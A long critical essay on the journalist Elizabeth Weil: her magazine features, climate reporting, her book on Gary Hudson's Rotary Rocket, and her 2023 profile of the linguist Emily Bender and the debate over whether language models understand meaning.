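# Elizabeth Weil: a magazine journalist and her 2023 profiles of Emily Bender and Sam Altman

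## Weil's career in magazines, books and climate reporting

Elizabeth Weil is an American features writer who lives in San Francisco. She has written for magazines since the mid-1990s, mostly about athletes, families and crime, and from 2020 about climate change in California. Readers interested in artificial intelligence know her for two long profiles that New York Magazine published in 2023. One is about Emily M. Bender, a linguist and critic of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The other is about Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. Weil built both profiles from interviews, observed scenes and the testimony of others.

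Weil wrote the two AI profiles late in a career in which she had covered very little computing. She had spent those years learning to get people to talk about themselves.

### Magazine work to 2019

Weil finished high school in 1987, and her classmates voted her most likely to succeed, according to Wellesley Free Library's *Wellesley High School Writer*. In 2017 an interviewer in Nieman Storyboard's *Annotation Tuesday Elizabeth Weil and the Curse of the Bahia Emerald* put her magazine career at 22 years, which places its start around 1995. She first wanted to write about big subjects such as the death penalty, and later about love, according to the author note on AbeBooks' *Elizabeth Weil* page. She wrote about maternity when her children were small, about education when they started school, and about sport and science because she liked them.

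Weil wrote mainly for The New York Times Magazine, where she was for years a "contributing writer", a freelance role despite the staff-sounding title. She told Nieman Storyboard that her contract set a number of stories per year and a fee for each, but the magazine had no duty to assign them and paid only for those she did. At the outdoor magazine Outside, the same title carried no commitment at all. She had asked for both titles, and advised other freelancers, especially young women, to do the same.

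The articles listed on her page at Longform, a site that recommended long magazine journalism, give a fair idea of her range. For the Times Magazine she profiled the snowboarder Shaun White (2014), the teenage runner Mary Cain (2015), the San Francisco gang figure Raymond "Shrimp Boy" Chow (2015) and Aleksander Doba, who crossed the Atlantic alone by kayak at 70 (2018). She also profiled the skier Mikaela Shiffrin for Outside (2017) and wrote about a mobile classroom in San Francisco's poorest neighborhoods for California Sunday (2019). The host of REI's outdoors podcast *Wild Ideas Worth Living* introduced her as a writer about people who adventure for a larger purpose, though more of the articles on the list are about people who cannot leave something alone.

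Weil's "The Curse of the Bahia Emerald", which Wired published in March 2017, is about men fighting over a 752-pound lump of Brazilian rock and crystal that might be worth $925 million or about $100. She first wrote it as a straight story for the Times, but that version failed because the claimants contradicted one another even under oath. The version that worked made their unreliability obvious. She told Nieman Storyboard that her rule for such sources is to make clear that a person is telling a story and that the story is not a set of facts. In the same interview, she said that she almost never writes about things that are "actually super important in the world", so part of her job is to entertain. That remark fits her work up to 2017 but stopped fitting soon afterwards.

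By then she cared most about voice, by which she means character and emotion. She wants readers to feel how a place or a person struck her, and she thinks a writer who hides that is only pretending to be neutral. She made a similar point about interviewing on the Longform podcast in 2020, saying that journalists endlessly ask people for painful and private things and "you have to be willing to be in that conversation too", or at least to think about why you are not.

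### "In the Ashes of Ghost Ship"

The best record of how Weil works is Nieman Storyboard's *On trial for the Ghost Ship warehouse fire*, in which she goes almost paragraph by paragraph through *In the Ashes of Ghost Ship*, her 2018 cover story for the Times Magazine. The Ghost Ship was an Oakland warehouse where a collective of artists lived, and 36 people died in a fire during a concert there on December 2, 2016. Weil wrote about Max Harris, a resident in his twenties who cleaned, collected the rent and dealt with the landlords in exchange for a free place to live. Prosecutors charged Harris and Derick Almena, who held the lease, with 36 counts of involuntary manslaughter each. The East Bay Times had already won a Pulitzer Prize for its coverage of the fire, and Weil assumed that some other magazine writer had got to Harris, but none had.

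She gained access to Harris through his lawyer, who had also represented Chow and trusted her. She interviewed Harris in jail 10 or 12 times. On the early visits she came as a member of the public and could not bring a notebook or pen, so she mostly listened, and when he told her something good she asked him to repeat it by phone while she recorded. Later she applied as a journalist and got two hours at a time with a tape recorder. Her questions narrowed as the draft took shape. Harris first outlined the whole story, then went back over parts of it in detail, and near the end she asked about small facts, such as what someone wore or how a room looked. She also read the transcripts of the preliminary hearings, spoke to eight former residents and used her own money to pay a journalism student to help with research.

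Weil's first draft opened with the fire. The published version opens with Harris in the jail yard, moving insects out of the way before the other inmates start playing basketball. One day he talks a man out of keeping a praying mantis in his cell, and two days later he finds the mantis crushed on the ground. Weil knew as soon as she heard the anecdote that it captured her whole subject, in which a gentle person makes a well-meant choice and something dies.

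Much of the article's discussion of blame draws on documents and local reporting. Oakland's fire department had no fire marshal or assistant fire marshal between 2011 and 2015. More than half a dozen city employees had been inside the warehouse, and body-camera footage from 2015 shows a police officer saying that one spark would be enough. An electrician had told the landlords that the wiring was "grossly unsafe" and needed another $15,000 of work, which nobody did. Prosecutors did not charge the landlords. Residents who testified denied that Harris had been anyone's second in command, and one compared him to Cinderella.

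The portrait of Harris is less firmly sourced. It draws on Harris, his mother, his friends, his teachers and letters of support in the court file, and nearly all of these people wished him well. Weil had told the lawyer from the start that she would write a profile and would not reinvestigate the case, and she later said that she felt maternal toward Harris. Almena gave her only a few phone calls and a 30-minute visit through thick glass, late in the process. Weil also missed the August 2018 hearing at which bereaved parents addressed the two men. She relied on the transcript and Harris's description of the day, though the scene reads as if she had been in the courtroom.

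At the end of that hearing, the judge threw out a plea deal that would have sentenced Harris to six years and Almena to nine. The judge accepted that Harris had shown remorse from the outset, but the deal had to cover both men or neither. About a month after Weil's article appeared, the court issued a gag order in the case, and she thinks the article was part of the reason. Harris was acquitted in September 2019, as Longform noted beside its link to the story.

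### The books

Weil said she got her habit of interviewing someone repeatedly about a single scene from working on other people's books. She is the sole author of two books. The first, *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus*, is about a private spaceship company, and the second, *No Cheating, No Dying* (2012), is a memoir of marriage.

Weil collaborated on at least three more books, helping other people write in their own voices. Penguin Random House's *Elizabeth Weil* page credits *Age Is Just a Number* to the Olympic swimmer Dara Torres "with" Weil. The show notes for her Longform interview list *Off the Sidelines*, by the US senator Kirsten Gillibrand, among the works discussed. The best known is *The Girl Who Smiled Beads*, the memoir of Clemantine Wamariya, who fled Rwanda as a child and grew up partly in the United States. Wamariya and Weil had already written an article about Wamariya's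 life for the online magazine Matter in 2015.

### Climate reporting at ProPublica

ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, hired Weil to cover California and climate, and by September 2020 she was publishing there regularly. She kept the voice of her earlier work, even on a subject as important as climate.

For *They Know How to Prevent Megafires. Why Won't Anybody Listen?*, Weil (2020) interviewed people who had predicted the fires then burning across a million acres of California. One of them, Tim Ingalsbee, started fighting wildfires in 1980, earned a doctorate in environmental sociology and founded a group to lobby for a different fire policy. He told her that every year he warned of disaster, nobody listened, and then it came. He and the other veterans she called argue that California's landscape evolved to burn. For more than a century, agencies have put out fires even where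 they threatened no one, so dead wood and brush have piled up, and a hotter, drier climate now turns that fuel into fires no crew can stop. They recommend burning on purpose, in patches and in mild conditions, so that a later wildfire keeps running into ground with little left to burn.

She writes that researchers estimate between 4.4 and 11.8 million acres burned each year in prehistoric California, while land agencies deliberately burned about 30,000 acres a year from 1982 to 1998 and about 13,000 a year from 1999 to 2017. She also cites a paper in Nature Sustainability that put the backlog at 20 million acres, roughly the area of Maine. The annual figures are not directly comparable, because the prehistoric estimate covers all fire, while the modern figures leave out wildfires, which burn far more land than the agencies do. The gap in deliberate burning is still enormous, but somewhat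 smaller than the figures suggest.

Why, then, do agencies avoid controlled burns? The most convincing part of Weil's answer is about incentives:

- A wildfire counts as an emergency. Crews earn hazard pay and can drive bulldozers into protected wilderness. A planned burn has to meet every environmental rule, including limits on smoke, and managers told of spending thousands of dollars on preparations only for air-quality regulators to stop the burn.
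- An official who lights a burn that escapes can face liability, more easily in California than in some other states. An official who decides not to light one typically suffers nothing.
- Suppression is a large business. Cal Fire, the state firefighting agency, never spent more than $100 million in a year before 1999 and spent $773 million in 2017–18, and private contractors supply much of the equipment and support.

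Weil ranks culture above all of these. The US Forest Service began in 1905 with a military outlook, and San Francisco burned the following year. The influence of culture is harder to test, but the American Southeast gives her view some support. People there treat deliberate fire as a public good and burn more than twice as many acres a year as California does.

Everyone Weil quotes wants more burning, and Cal Fire did not answer her before publication. This probably matters little for the science, since Malcolm North, a Forest Service ecologist, told her he knew of no meaningful dissent, but it matters more for the question of motives, because the article criticizes Cal Fire without including the agency's explanation. Weil also sometimes overstates the facts. She describes a record temperature of 130 degrees as more than half the boiling point of water, a ratio that is meaningless on the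 Fahrenheit scale.

*The Climate Crisis Is Worse Than You Can Imagine* (2021), a profile republished by Sentient Media, returns to the subject of experts whom nobody heeds, this time through Peter Kalmus and his household. Kalmus was finishing a doctorate in astrophysics and expecting his first child when he heard a lecture on how much more energy the Earth takes in than it gives off, and he never got over it. He calculated his own emissions and showed his wife, Sharon Kunde, a pie chart of them. He gave up flying, kept chickens, collected unsellable food from a supermarket, installed a composting toilet and converted an old Mercedes to run on biodiesel. The car kept breaking down with the family inside it. In 2012 he left astrophysics for earth science.

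Weil asks in her own voice how anyone can face the truth about climate change when they may lose their sanity by doing so. She draws her evidence from the marriage of Kalmus and Kunde. Kunde wanted to write a novel and felt that her husband's cause always came before it. Their younger son held climate strikes outside city hall, while the elder said he didn't really think about the subject. In September 2020, with a wildfire five miles from the house, Kalmus shouted at Kunde that they never talked about climate change, and she threw a laundry basket and answered that their entire lives were about it.

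One family this unusual can't show how people in general respond to alarm, and Weil's passages about what "we" do when we turn away from the facts are more reflection than evidence. She does show in detail a man who is right about the physics but cannot get the people closest to him to go along with him. She is fair to both him and Kunde. When they disagree about how much food he used to bring home (he says three boxes, Kunde says seven or eight), she prints both numbers without choosing between them.

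Weil's most decorated work at ProPublica was "Postcard From Thermal," which she reported with the visual journalist Mauricio Rodríguez Pons. It follows Pedro Nicolas and Maria de Jesus Diego Bautista, farmworkers raising two children in a dilapidated trailer in the California desert, less than 30 miles from golf courses and swimming pools. The family lived with arsenic in the water and dust storms outside. ProPublica credits the series with prompting a line in the state budget for low-income housing in Thermal, and the prize judges noted that the family had moved into far better housing.

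### Honours

Some biographies of Weil do not distinguish the awards she won from those for which she was a finalist. When ProPublica announced her hiring, it listed three awards for her magazine work: a New York Press Club Award for feature reporting, a Lowell Thomas Award for travel writing and a GLAAD award for coverage of LGBT issues. It listed her as a finalist for a National Magazine Award, a James Beard Award for food writing and a Dart Award for coverage of trauma. Penguin Random House's *Elizabeth Weil* page makes the same distinction, but the Wellesley Free Library biography says she has "won awards" for food writing and for coverage of trauma. *The Girl Who Smiled Beads* was a New York Times bestseller and was longlisted for the Andrew Carnegie Medal.

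The Thermal series won ProPublica and its partners the John B. Oakes Award for environmental journalism in 2022. Columbia Journalism School's *ProPublica Wins 2022 John B. Oakes Award for Climate Gap Series* (2022) lists four journalists, with Weil first. The series also received an honorable mention from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Weil also lists an Emmy on her website, but doesn't give the category or the work it was for.

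### New York Magazine and San Francisco

By early 2023 Weil was writing for New York Magazine. According to her website, she is a feature writer there and teaches at the UC Berkeley School of Journalism. She continued to write about California and the climate. Longreads, another site that recommends long articles, lists her "This Isn't the California I Married", about living with near-constant wildfire, and a piece on climate protest in which she takes seriously the tactic of throwing soup at a van Gogh.

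Between her profiles of Bender in March 2023 and Altman in September, Weil published *Spiraling in San Francisco's Doom Loop*, an essay about her own city. A "doom loop" is a self-reinforcing decline in which offices empty, tax revenue falls, services and streets get worse, and more people leave. The essay begins in 2019 with Marc Benioff, founder of the software company Salesforce, looking out over San Francisco from the top of his company's tower. In an excerpt that Longreads ran under the same title, Weil apologizes to her neighbors, who hate such articles, and admits that she set out to debunk the idea but could not. In the first three months of 2023, 200 San Franciscans died of overdoses or, in her looser word, "OD'ed", 41 percent more than a year earlier. A security guard told her the streets reminded him of the zombies in a video game.

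## The book about a private spaceship company

Weil moved to California while reporting her first book, *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus*, which Bantam published in October 2002. The book is about Gary Hudson, a self-taught rocket designer who founded Rotary Rocket in 1996. He wanted to carry people and satellites into orbit for a fraction of the usual price. The company's only vehicle reached a height of about 75 feet.

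Hudson was seven when Sputnik flew and nineteen when Neil Armstrong walked on the moon. In the first chapter of *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus*, which is on the book's Barnes & Noble page, he traces his ambition to a 1954 children's primer that included a timetable for space liners. He and his wife, Anne, still called the primer "the book" and kept a copy behind glass. Weil first visited his office in the fall of 1997, when he was 47. He had decorated it with models of three of his earlier rockets and drawings of a fourth. He told her that all of them had been doomed from the start, just as the new one was "fated to succeed".

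### The Roton

The new one was the Roton, a crewed vehicle that would go up, come back, land under control and fly again the next day. Hudson wanted it to be single-stage-to-orbit, meaning that it would reach orbit without dropping any part of itself on the way. Ordinary rockets shed empty tanks and engines as they climb, so that they don't have to push dead weight the whole way. A single-stage vehicle has to carry everything, and the rocket equation gives the share of its takeoff weight that can arrive in orbit:

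$$\frac{m_{\text{orbit}}}{m_{\text{takeoff}}} = e^{-\Delta v / v_e}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the total speed the engines must supply, including the speed lost to gravity and air resistance, and $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust. The share is very small. People discussed the numbers on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, where Hudson and Henry Spencer, a well-informed outsider, posted alongside Rotary's engineers and its critics (Hudson and Spencer, 1998). One skeptic assumed a takeoff weight of 400,000 pounds, a payload of 7,000 pounds, a $\Delta v$ of 9,100 meters per second and an exhaust speed of about 3,000 meters per second. On those figures, the empty vehicle could weigh only 12,000 pounds.

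Doug Jones, a Rotary engineer, replied that the company expected a faster exhaust, a little over 3,400 meters per second. That raises the total allowance for the tanks, engines, cockpit, heat shield and landing gear to about 21,000 pounds, or roughly 5 percent of the takeoff weight. If those parts were a third heavier than planned, the Roton could carry no payload.

Hudson thought the weight was achievable. He pointed out that an upper stage of the Saturn rockets would be almost 97 percent propellant if filled with kerosene and liquid oxygen. His critics answered that such stages flew only once and didn't have to survive the return to Earth. Hudson conceded that the combination of technologies was "challenging", and in HobbySpace's 2003 *Interview with Gary Hudson*, he wished for a planet the size of Venus, where single-stage flight would be easy.

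Hudson kept reminding people that the idea for the Roton came from his colleague Bevin McKinney. McKinney's first design had helicopter blades with rockets at their tips. The blades would help lift the vehicle through the lower atmosphere and later land it. Their spin would also fling propellant outward into the engines, which removed the need for heavy pumps. Hudson told HobbySpace that this version could have put "a couple of people and a ham sandwich" into orbit. But investors wanted a satellite launcher, and the satellites customers planned grew from about 1,000 pounds to about 7,000.

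So the company redesigned the Roton as a tall cone. The engine was now a spinning wheel at the base, with dozens of small combustion chambers around its rim, and its rotation still pumped the propellant. The rotor moved to the nose and was used only for landing. The vehicle would re-enter base first, protected by a water-cooled heat shield. According to David Darling, the rotor would spin freely behind the vehicle and keep it steady until it slowed below the speed of sound, and the pilots would then glide it down like an unpowered helicopter. Small hydrogen peroxide rockets at the blade tips would give them extra control just before touchdown.

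### What flew, and how the money ran out

Rotary built one full-size test vehicle, 63 to 65 feet tall depending on the source, with no main engine or heat shield. When Rotary rolled it out in March 1999, FlightGlobal reported that the rotor came from a Sikorsky helicopter and that the company planned to reach orbit by the end of 2000.

The vehicle flew three times. The first flight, in July 1999, was three hops that reached eight feet and lasted 4 minutes 40 seconds in all, according to Aviation Week's *Roton Hops*. In September it hovered at 20 feet for two and a half minutes. In October it flew 4,300 feet along a runway in Mojave at more than 50 miles an hour, as the company announced in SpaceNews' *Vehicle Flies 4,300 feet at over 50 mph* (1999). Hudson admitted that it was "a handful to fly", which he blamed mostly on shortcuts in the controls. The flights showed that two very good test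 pilots could land the vehicle, but they did not test whether a Roton could reach orbit.

By then Rotary had given up its spinning engine. In June 1999 it switched to a planned derivative of NASA's Fastrac engine and laid off about a third of its staff. Hudson always maintained that the original engine would have worked. He wrote on Usenet that he dropped it because it was frightening investors.

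Hudson needed about $150 million and raised a little over $30 million, much of it from the telecom millionaire Walt Anderson. His business plan depended on companies that meant to cover the Earth with hundreds of communications satellites and would need cheap launches to replace them. Two of the leading companies, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt, and investors left. Hudson was out of the company by the summer of 2000, and it closed soon afterwards.

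### How Weil reported it

To prepare for her first visit, Weil read an admiring history of the alternative space movement, and she flew to San Francisco half in love with the idea. She followed Hudson for two years according to the publisher, or three by her own count. Publishers Weekly's *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus* (2002) describes her attending conventions, speeches and employee barbecues, befriending Anne Hudson, and listening at length to Hudson as he tried to raise money. She also spent time with the engineers, test pilots and technicians in Mojave.

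Weil also had access to Anderson, who gets a chapter largely about another of his investments, MirCorp, a company that tried to turn the abandoned Russian space station Mir into a commercial outpost. She wrote about him for The New York Times Magazine in July 2000, describing him as so unremarkable that people could hardly remember his face. The novelist Damien Broderick shared the article with a mailing list in *Walter Anderson, the D D Harriman of 2000* (2000), calling it "long and interesting if obtuse".

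Weil opens the first chapter by recalling that Hudson told her he had only ever been interested in the future. "I should have asked questions but I didn't," she writes. She lists the signals she missed, including his constant references to Star Trek and the near-total lack of successful aerospace experience on his employees' resumes. Later in the same visit, she asked why he had kept building rockets through decades when the government would never have let him fly them. He replied, "Why does a fundamentalist pray?" She thinks she should have considered his answer more closely too.

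The admission affects how far to trust the reporting, because Hudson was not always a straightforward source and a reporter who did not ask technical questions was poorly placed to notice. He told the Usenet group in 2000 that the company had announced the Roton with drawings of a version it never intended to build because, he said, the press doesn't care about details. He added that he "enjoyed spreading around a bit of disinformation".

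### Her judgment of Hudson

Weil writes on the first page that by cutting himself loose from the past and the present, Hudson had "moored himself to nothing at all". The Kirkus review of *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus* says she portrays him as an eternal boy, charming, restless and asocial, who believes that the ordinary world hides his genius.

But she is not contemptuous of him. In the best scene of the first chapter, Hudson lectures her on the satellite market and how he will cut the price of launch from $5,000 a pound to $1,000. She stares at him, and he gives up the pitch and says he doesn't want to open the space frontier "for the goddamn machines". He wanted to send people, but satellites were what he could sell. Spencer, who had no reason to flatter him, also saw him as a zealot forced by circumstances to act like a businessman.

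Weil quotes other people for much of the rest. One employee concedes that some call Hudson crazy and says that "their souls are dust". The manager of the test site tells her that the team likes to set the bar slightly higher than it can reach, a remark more damaging from an insider than it would be from a critic. An aerospace engineer gives her the technical case against the Roton, criticizing its fuel, number of stages, hardware and business model.

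Kirkus Reviews adds that "tests bear this out", but the test vehicle had no main engine, so its three flights could not have tested the claim about fuel and stages.

Hudson blamed the failure on "lack of market". He had every reason to prefer that explanation to the one Weil's book implies, that his character had a great deal to do with it, but the record of his competitors supports him. Perhaps only a dreamer would have started such a company, but soberer people failed too. Several companies with more conventional designs could not raise enough money in the same years. One of them, Kistler Aerospace, had spent about $500 million without flying, according to Hudson's account of its chief's testimony to Congress. Spencer noted that the Roton had attracted more money than several less risky projects.

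He was harder on himself in the HobbySpace interview. He called Rotary a train wreck in which everyone could see that the bridge was out, and said the company should have walked away when the satellites outgrew the first design. He regretted going public before he had all the cash, splitting the staff between the Bay Area and Mojave, and some of his hiring. He suggested that the full story was best left for "another forum, such as a book", but did not mention Weil's book, which had come out the previous October.

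### What reviewers made of it

General reviewers mostly liked the writing but were less sure about Hudson. The San Francisco Chronicle called the book "fun, fast-paced and entertaining", a line the publisher quotes on Penguin Random House's *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus* page. Publishers Weekly found the prose simple and occasionally elegant, but thought Hudson unlikable and wanted more passion from Weil. It considered her an impartial observer, which is odd because she admits to having been swept up. John Walker, an entrepreneur and investor in Rotary, had nearly the opposite complaint in his 2013 review. In Fourmilab's *They All Laughed at Christopher Columbus*, he finds her descriptions of herself among the rocket people "a bit precious". The first chapter supports his complaint, since Weil spends most of a paragraph imagining that a freeway interchange might launch Hudson's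 car into the sky.

Walker still thought the book was superb. He valued it as a rare honest account of a big project that ended badly, in a genre full of founders congratulating themselves. His praise counts for more than most because he had lost money on the Roton and understood how it worked.

The Space Review, an online magazine about the space business, reviewed the book much less favorably. It made three complaints that deserve different answers.

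The first criticism is that the book has very little engineering, no photographs and only a few simple drawings, so readers can't find out what went wrong. Walker also wished the book had photographs. This seems to me a fair criticism of the book's design.

A general audience can understand the problem of weight, and readers who don't understand it can't tell whether Hudson was attempting something impossible or just very hard.

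The Space Review also objected that Weil magnifies the quirks of Rotary's staff, such as an interest in anti-aging medicine or a taste for skateboards and tattoos, until ordinary people look eccentric. Her introduction of Anne Hudson partly supports this criticism. Within a paragraph or so, Anne has twitching hands and plastic braces, spills the cream, and says she poured a prescription down the sink, none of which helps explain a rocket company. Other odd details are useful. Some of Hudson's peers marked the anniversary of the moon landing with a dinner modeled on the Passover seder, which helps the reader understand why they kept going after so many failures.

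The most serious charge is inaccuracy. People who had worked at Rotary or knew it well wrote online that the book was full of errors, and hardly anyone there defended it. The Space Review said it could not judge the claims, while Walker noticed only "a few errors of fact". The first chapter does contain verifiable mistakes. Weil wrongly calls the television series Babylon 5 a spin-off of Star Trek. She places a version of Kennedy's line about doing things because they are hard in his 1961 announcement of the moon program, though he said it in 1962. She also writes that this announcement effectively ended the Air Force's experimental space planes, but the record X-15 flight she has just described took place in 1963. These mistakes don't affect her account of what she saw at Rotary, but they do suggest that she was better at observing than at research at this stage, and that the insiders' complaints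 probably did not come only from wounded pride.

### Private reusable rockets since then

Hudson told HobbySpace in 2003 that he was heartened to see rich people such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos paying for their own rocket projects. Musk's company, SpaceX, also nearly failed when its first rocket repeatedly fell short of orbit. The Planetary Society's *Space Policy Edition* (2021) noted that by 2021 SpaceX was reusing rockets and launching people into space. It used a two-stage rocket, landing the first stage and discarding the second. Nobody has flown a vehicle from Earth to orbit in a single stage.

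## The profile of Emily Bender, March 2023

Twenty years after her rocket book, Weil again wrote at length about a technology. *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023) profiles Emily M. Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who had spent years telling her field that language models don't understand what they write. New York Magazine published it online on March 1, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

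Weil doesn't explain in the article how she came to write it, and there seems to be no published account of the assignment elsewhere. She met Bender that winter in Bender's office, where a sheet of paper on the corkboard read TROUBLE MAKER, and sat in on Bender's weekly meeting with her students. She also talked to Bender's father, who told her he had no clue what his daughter talks about.

Weil shows where Bender's stubbornness comes from. As a student, Bender wrote her first grammar program in longhand at a bar while her boyfriend watched basketball. It worked, but her teaching assistant shrugged. After the university hired her in 2003, she noticed that people at computational linguistics conferences knew little about linguistics. By 2019 she was asking speakers which language they had worked on, though everyone knew it was English. Her colleagues now use the term "Bender Rule" for the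 principle that researchers should always name the language they worked on.

### The octopus

The article opens with a thought experiment from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, where NLU stands for natural-language understanding. Bender and her co-author, Alexander Koller, define form as whatever anyone can observe of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language:

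$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A model that learns only by predicting text sees plenty of $E$ and no $I$, so Bender and Koller argue that no quantity of text could teach it $M$. Their story about an octopus goes like this:

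1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies.
2. O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because it only has to hang together.
3. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. It answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did when similar words came up. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.
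4. A bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O can't help.

Weil takes the setup almost word for word from the paper and shortens the rest. She leaves out the exchange about the catapult and presents the catapult as the advice the octopus should have given about the bear. In her ending, A feels duped and the octopus is exposed as a fraud, while in the original the bear eats A before she notices anything. The new ending does little harm, but the missing exchange was the best part of the argument for Weil's purposes. It shows a person finding sense in an empty reply, which is what worries Bender about chatbots.

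Weil then presents Bender's conclusion as fact. She writes that LLMs are "great at mimicry and bad at facts" and that, like the octopus, they have no access to the things words refer to. Researchers had disputed this for years. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the argument began with a blog post and a long Twitter thread in 2018, and Bender and Koller's paper won an award at a 2020 conference amid lively disagreement.

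In the comments on *Linguist vs. Chatbots*, a post on the blog Language Hat, a reader of the profile soon objected that most people have never fought a bear either. They would fall back on things they had heard, and O could have picked those up from the cable. The reader also thought that saying O "has no referents" assumes the conclusion, and that whether a model builds some internal picture of the world is a question for experiments.

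Bender later devised a version without the bear. In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (2023), a lecture at a Toronto hospital, she asked her audience to imagine the National Library of Thailand with all pictures and all text in other languages removed. She asked whether a visitor with unlimited time and Thai food, but nobody to talk to, could learn Thai there. People suggest looking for a translation of a book they know well, and Bender answers that this relies on knowledge from outside the library. This is a better argument than the octopus because it's about how anyone could start to learn a language, rather than what a clever mimic would fail to say.

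### The parrots paper and Altman's tweet

Bender's better-known animal metaphor is the "stochastic parrot", a term she coined for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. It comes from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she published in March 2021 with three co-authors, among them Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team. The paper gathers existing criticisms of large models, including that they absorb the internet's biases, are trained on too much data for anyone to inspect, use a lot of energy, and fix language as it stood when the data was collected.

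Google approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru refused, and Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru lost her job in December 2020 and Mitchell lost hers in February 2021, and both told the press that Google was retaliating. Weil writes that this happened "after the paper came out", but by her own dates both women had lost their jobs before then. So the fight was about whether Google would let its researchers publish the criticism at all, which is arguably worse for Google than anger at a paper already in print. Weil doesn't include Google's side. James Gleick (2025), in *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters*, is more careful about the disputed departures, writing that the two "resigned or were fired".

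On December 4, 2022, four days after ChatGPT came out, Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender told Weil that people make this kind of claim all the time because they badly want the models to be intelligent, so they lower their idea of a person until a model can match it. Gleick thought the tweet was less childish than it sounds, since the psychologist B. F. Skinner had also said the real mystery was whether people think.

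Weil openly sides with Bender. She writes "We are not parrots" without quotation marks, in a passage where her voice and Bender's are hard to separate. She quotes Altman only from his public statements, and she isn't always fair to them. For example, Altman had said he worried about "accidental misuse" in the short term. Weil explains that the term usually refers to a bad actor using AI to fool people, but that would be deliberate misuse.

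### The dispute with Christopher Manning

Bender's main opponent in the profile is Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory. His course on language processing had grown from about 40 students in 2000 to 650. Weil spoke to him in late February, and the print issue is dated February 27, so she can't have had long to think about his answers.

Weil presents the disagreement through a panel at a computational linguistics conference in July 2022. Bender argued that children learn language through relationships with the people who care for them. Manning said that children's learning is "self-supervised", like a language model's, and that facial expressions and head tilts add only marginal information. Weil describes the speakers' clothes, a purple sweater and a salmon shirt, but doesn't say whether she was in the room. The panel took place months before ChatGPT existed, so she may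 well have worked from a recording, as she worked from a transcript for the courtroom scene in her Ghost Ship article.

Weil leaves out Bender's evidence for her view of how children learn language. Bender and Koller cite research in which infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker but not from television or radio. They also mention Dutch children who watched German television by choice and didn't learn German. These studies show that children need other people, but not that a machine with vastly more text would need them too.

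Weil writes that Manning believes language "doesn't need to refer to anything outside itself". She says that he proposed the term distributional semantics in a recent paper, and she quotes his definition, that a word's meaning is "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears". Both statements are wrong, and the paper shows why.

In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022), Manning uses the term for what his field already did, and he cites a 2016 introduction to the subject. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the British linguist J. R. Firth taught that a word is known by the company it keeps and the American linguist Zellig Harris analyzed the elements of language by the environments they occur in. The term was common well before Manning's paper. It is a keyword of *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), and Bender and Koller's octopus paper has a section on the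 subject.

The error matters because Weil introduces Manning as an example of people who bend "the basic tenets of linguistics" to fit what the technology can do. He was defending a theory of meaning older than he was, whereas inventing a new one just as language models took off would have looked suspicious.

Manning's view is also less extreme than the one Weil gives him. He thinks meaning comes from a network of connections between a word and other things, both physical objects and other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows something about the word, and someone who has heard one knows more. Someone who has only been told that it resembles an oboe still knows a little, as does someone who has only read a novel in which shehnai players perform at a wedding. The novel's reader may also know things about Indian weddings that the person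 who held the instrument doesn't. Manning therefore treats meaning as a matter of degree, and says that language models have some of it, but that their grasp is often very incomplete and they need other kinds of data, such as images, to improve it.

Weil includes none of this in the profile. She quotes him saying that his case "isn't a very formal argument" and "just hits you", and that he finds meaning difficult to define. He did say those things, but readers couldn't tell from the profile that he had published an argument.

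Weil's history of the question is about half right. She writes that until recently philosophers and linguists agreed with Bender that meaning needs referents, the actual things and ideas that words pick out. Manning himself calls reference the dominant approach, but it never had universal support. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in 1953 that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics* treats that idea as central to the distributional tradition. Bender and Koller argue that Wittgenstein supports their side, because by "use" he meant what people do with language in the world, not statistics about text. Bender's theory also differs somewhat from the one Weil describes, since it ties words to what speakers intend, and people can have intentions about imaginary things.

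Manning doesn't appear to have replied to the profile, but he answered Bender and Koller in a conference talk, *Meaning and Intelligence in Language Models* (2024). He asked whether, if meaning requires contact with the world, a model acquires it as soon as someone adds pictures to its training. He thought not, since everything reaches the human brain as electrical signals. He granted that the real world may be special but denied that it's the only context that can give words meaning.

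Weil thinks Bender and Manning disagree most deeply over why anyone builds these machines. Manning is a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI, and Bender has no financial stake. Weil is right to disclose this, though it isn't evidence of who is right about meaning. Manning is more critical of the industry than his role as Bender's "nemesis" suggests. He told Weil that companies talk about ethical AI to avoid regulation. He favors laws but doesn't expect sensible ones soon, and he doesn't think anyone can stop the technology. He estimates that a person could spend about $12,000 to build a machine capable of producing disinformation.

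### "Counterfeit people"

In the second half of the article, Weil moves from whether chatbots understand to what they might do to people. In a lecture in Toronto, Bender defined dehumanization as failing to perceive another human as fully human. A man in the audience then asked why being human should matter so much, since some humans are awful and his dog is great. Bender replied that everyone deserves moral respect simply for being human.

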